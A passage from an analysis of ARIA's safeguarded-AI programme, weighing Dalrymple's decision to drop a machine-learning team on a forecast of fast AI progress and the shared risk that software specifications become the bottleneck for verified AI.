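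Even so, the change removed a hedge against slow AI progress. If progress had slowed after 2025, the companies might not have supplied the abilities that Dalrymple expected, and a dedicated team would have been more valuable. A funder who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely can still do well by paying for work that matters only in the other 20% of cases, since hardly anyone else will. But if progress is slow, ARIA has more time to restart the work later. It would lose some expertise by waiting but probably not the whole opportunity, whereas delay would do much more harm if progress were fast.

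The forecast has also come true only in part. AI has become very good at finding proofs, as Dalrymple expected. But the machine-learning team was also supposed to train AI to write world-models that experts could check, and to build a controller that was both certified and competitive. METR's measure of software tasks provides little evidence of progress on either goal, and better theorem-proving doesn't achieve them. Dalrymple's forecast was therefore a sound reason to stop paying for proof search but a weaker reason to cancel the whole area.

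ARIA, the start-ups and the AI companies now share a different risk, because they all expect progress in mathematics to carry over to real software. Metz reports that it is significantly harder to train AI for this, because software is messier than mathematics and someone must first specify how each program should behave. If people can't write good specifications fast enough, all these efforts will stall at the same point, however quickly the models improve. ARIA's work on human review is a partial hedge, and its red team should be among the first to notice this problem. If most successful attacks exploit something the specification left out, faster proof search won't help much.
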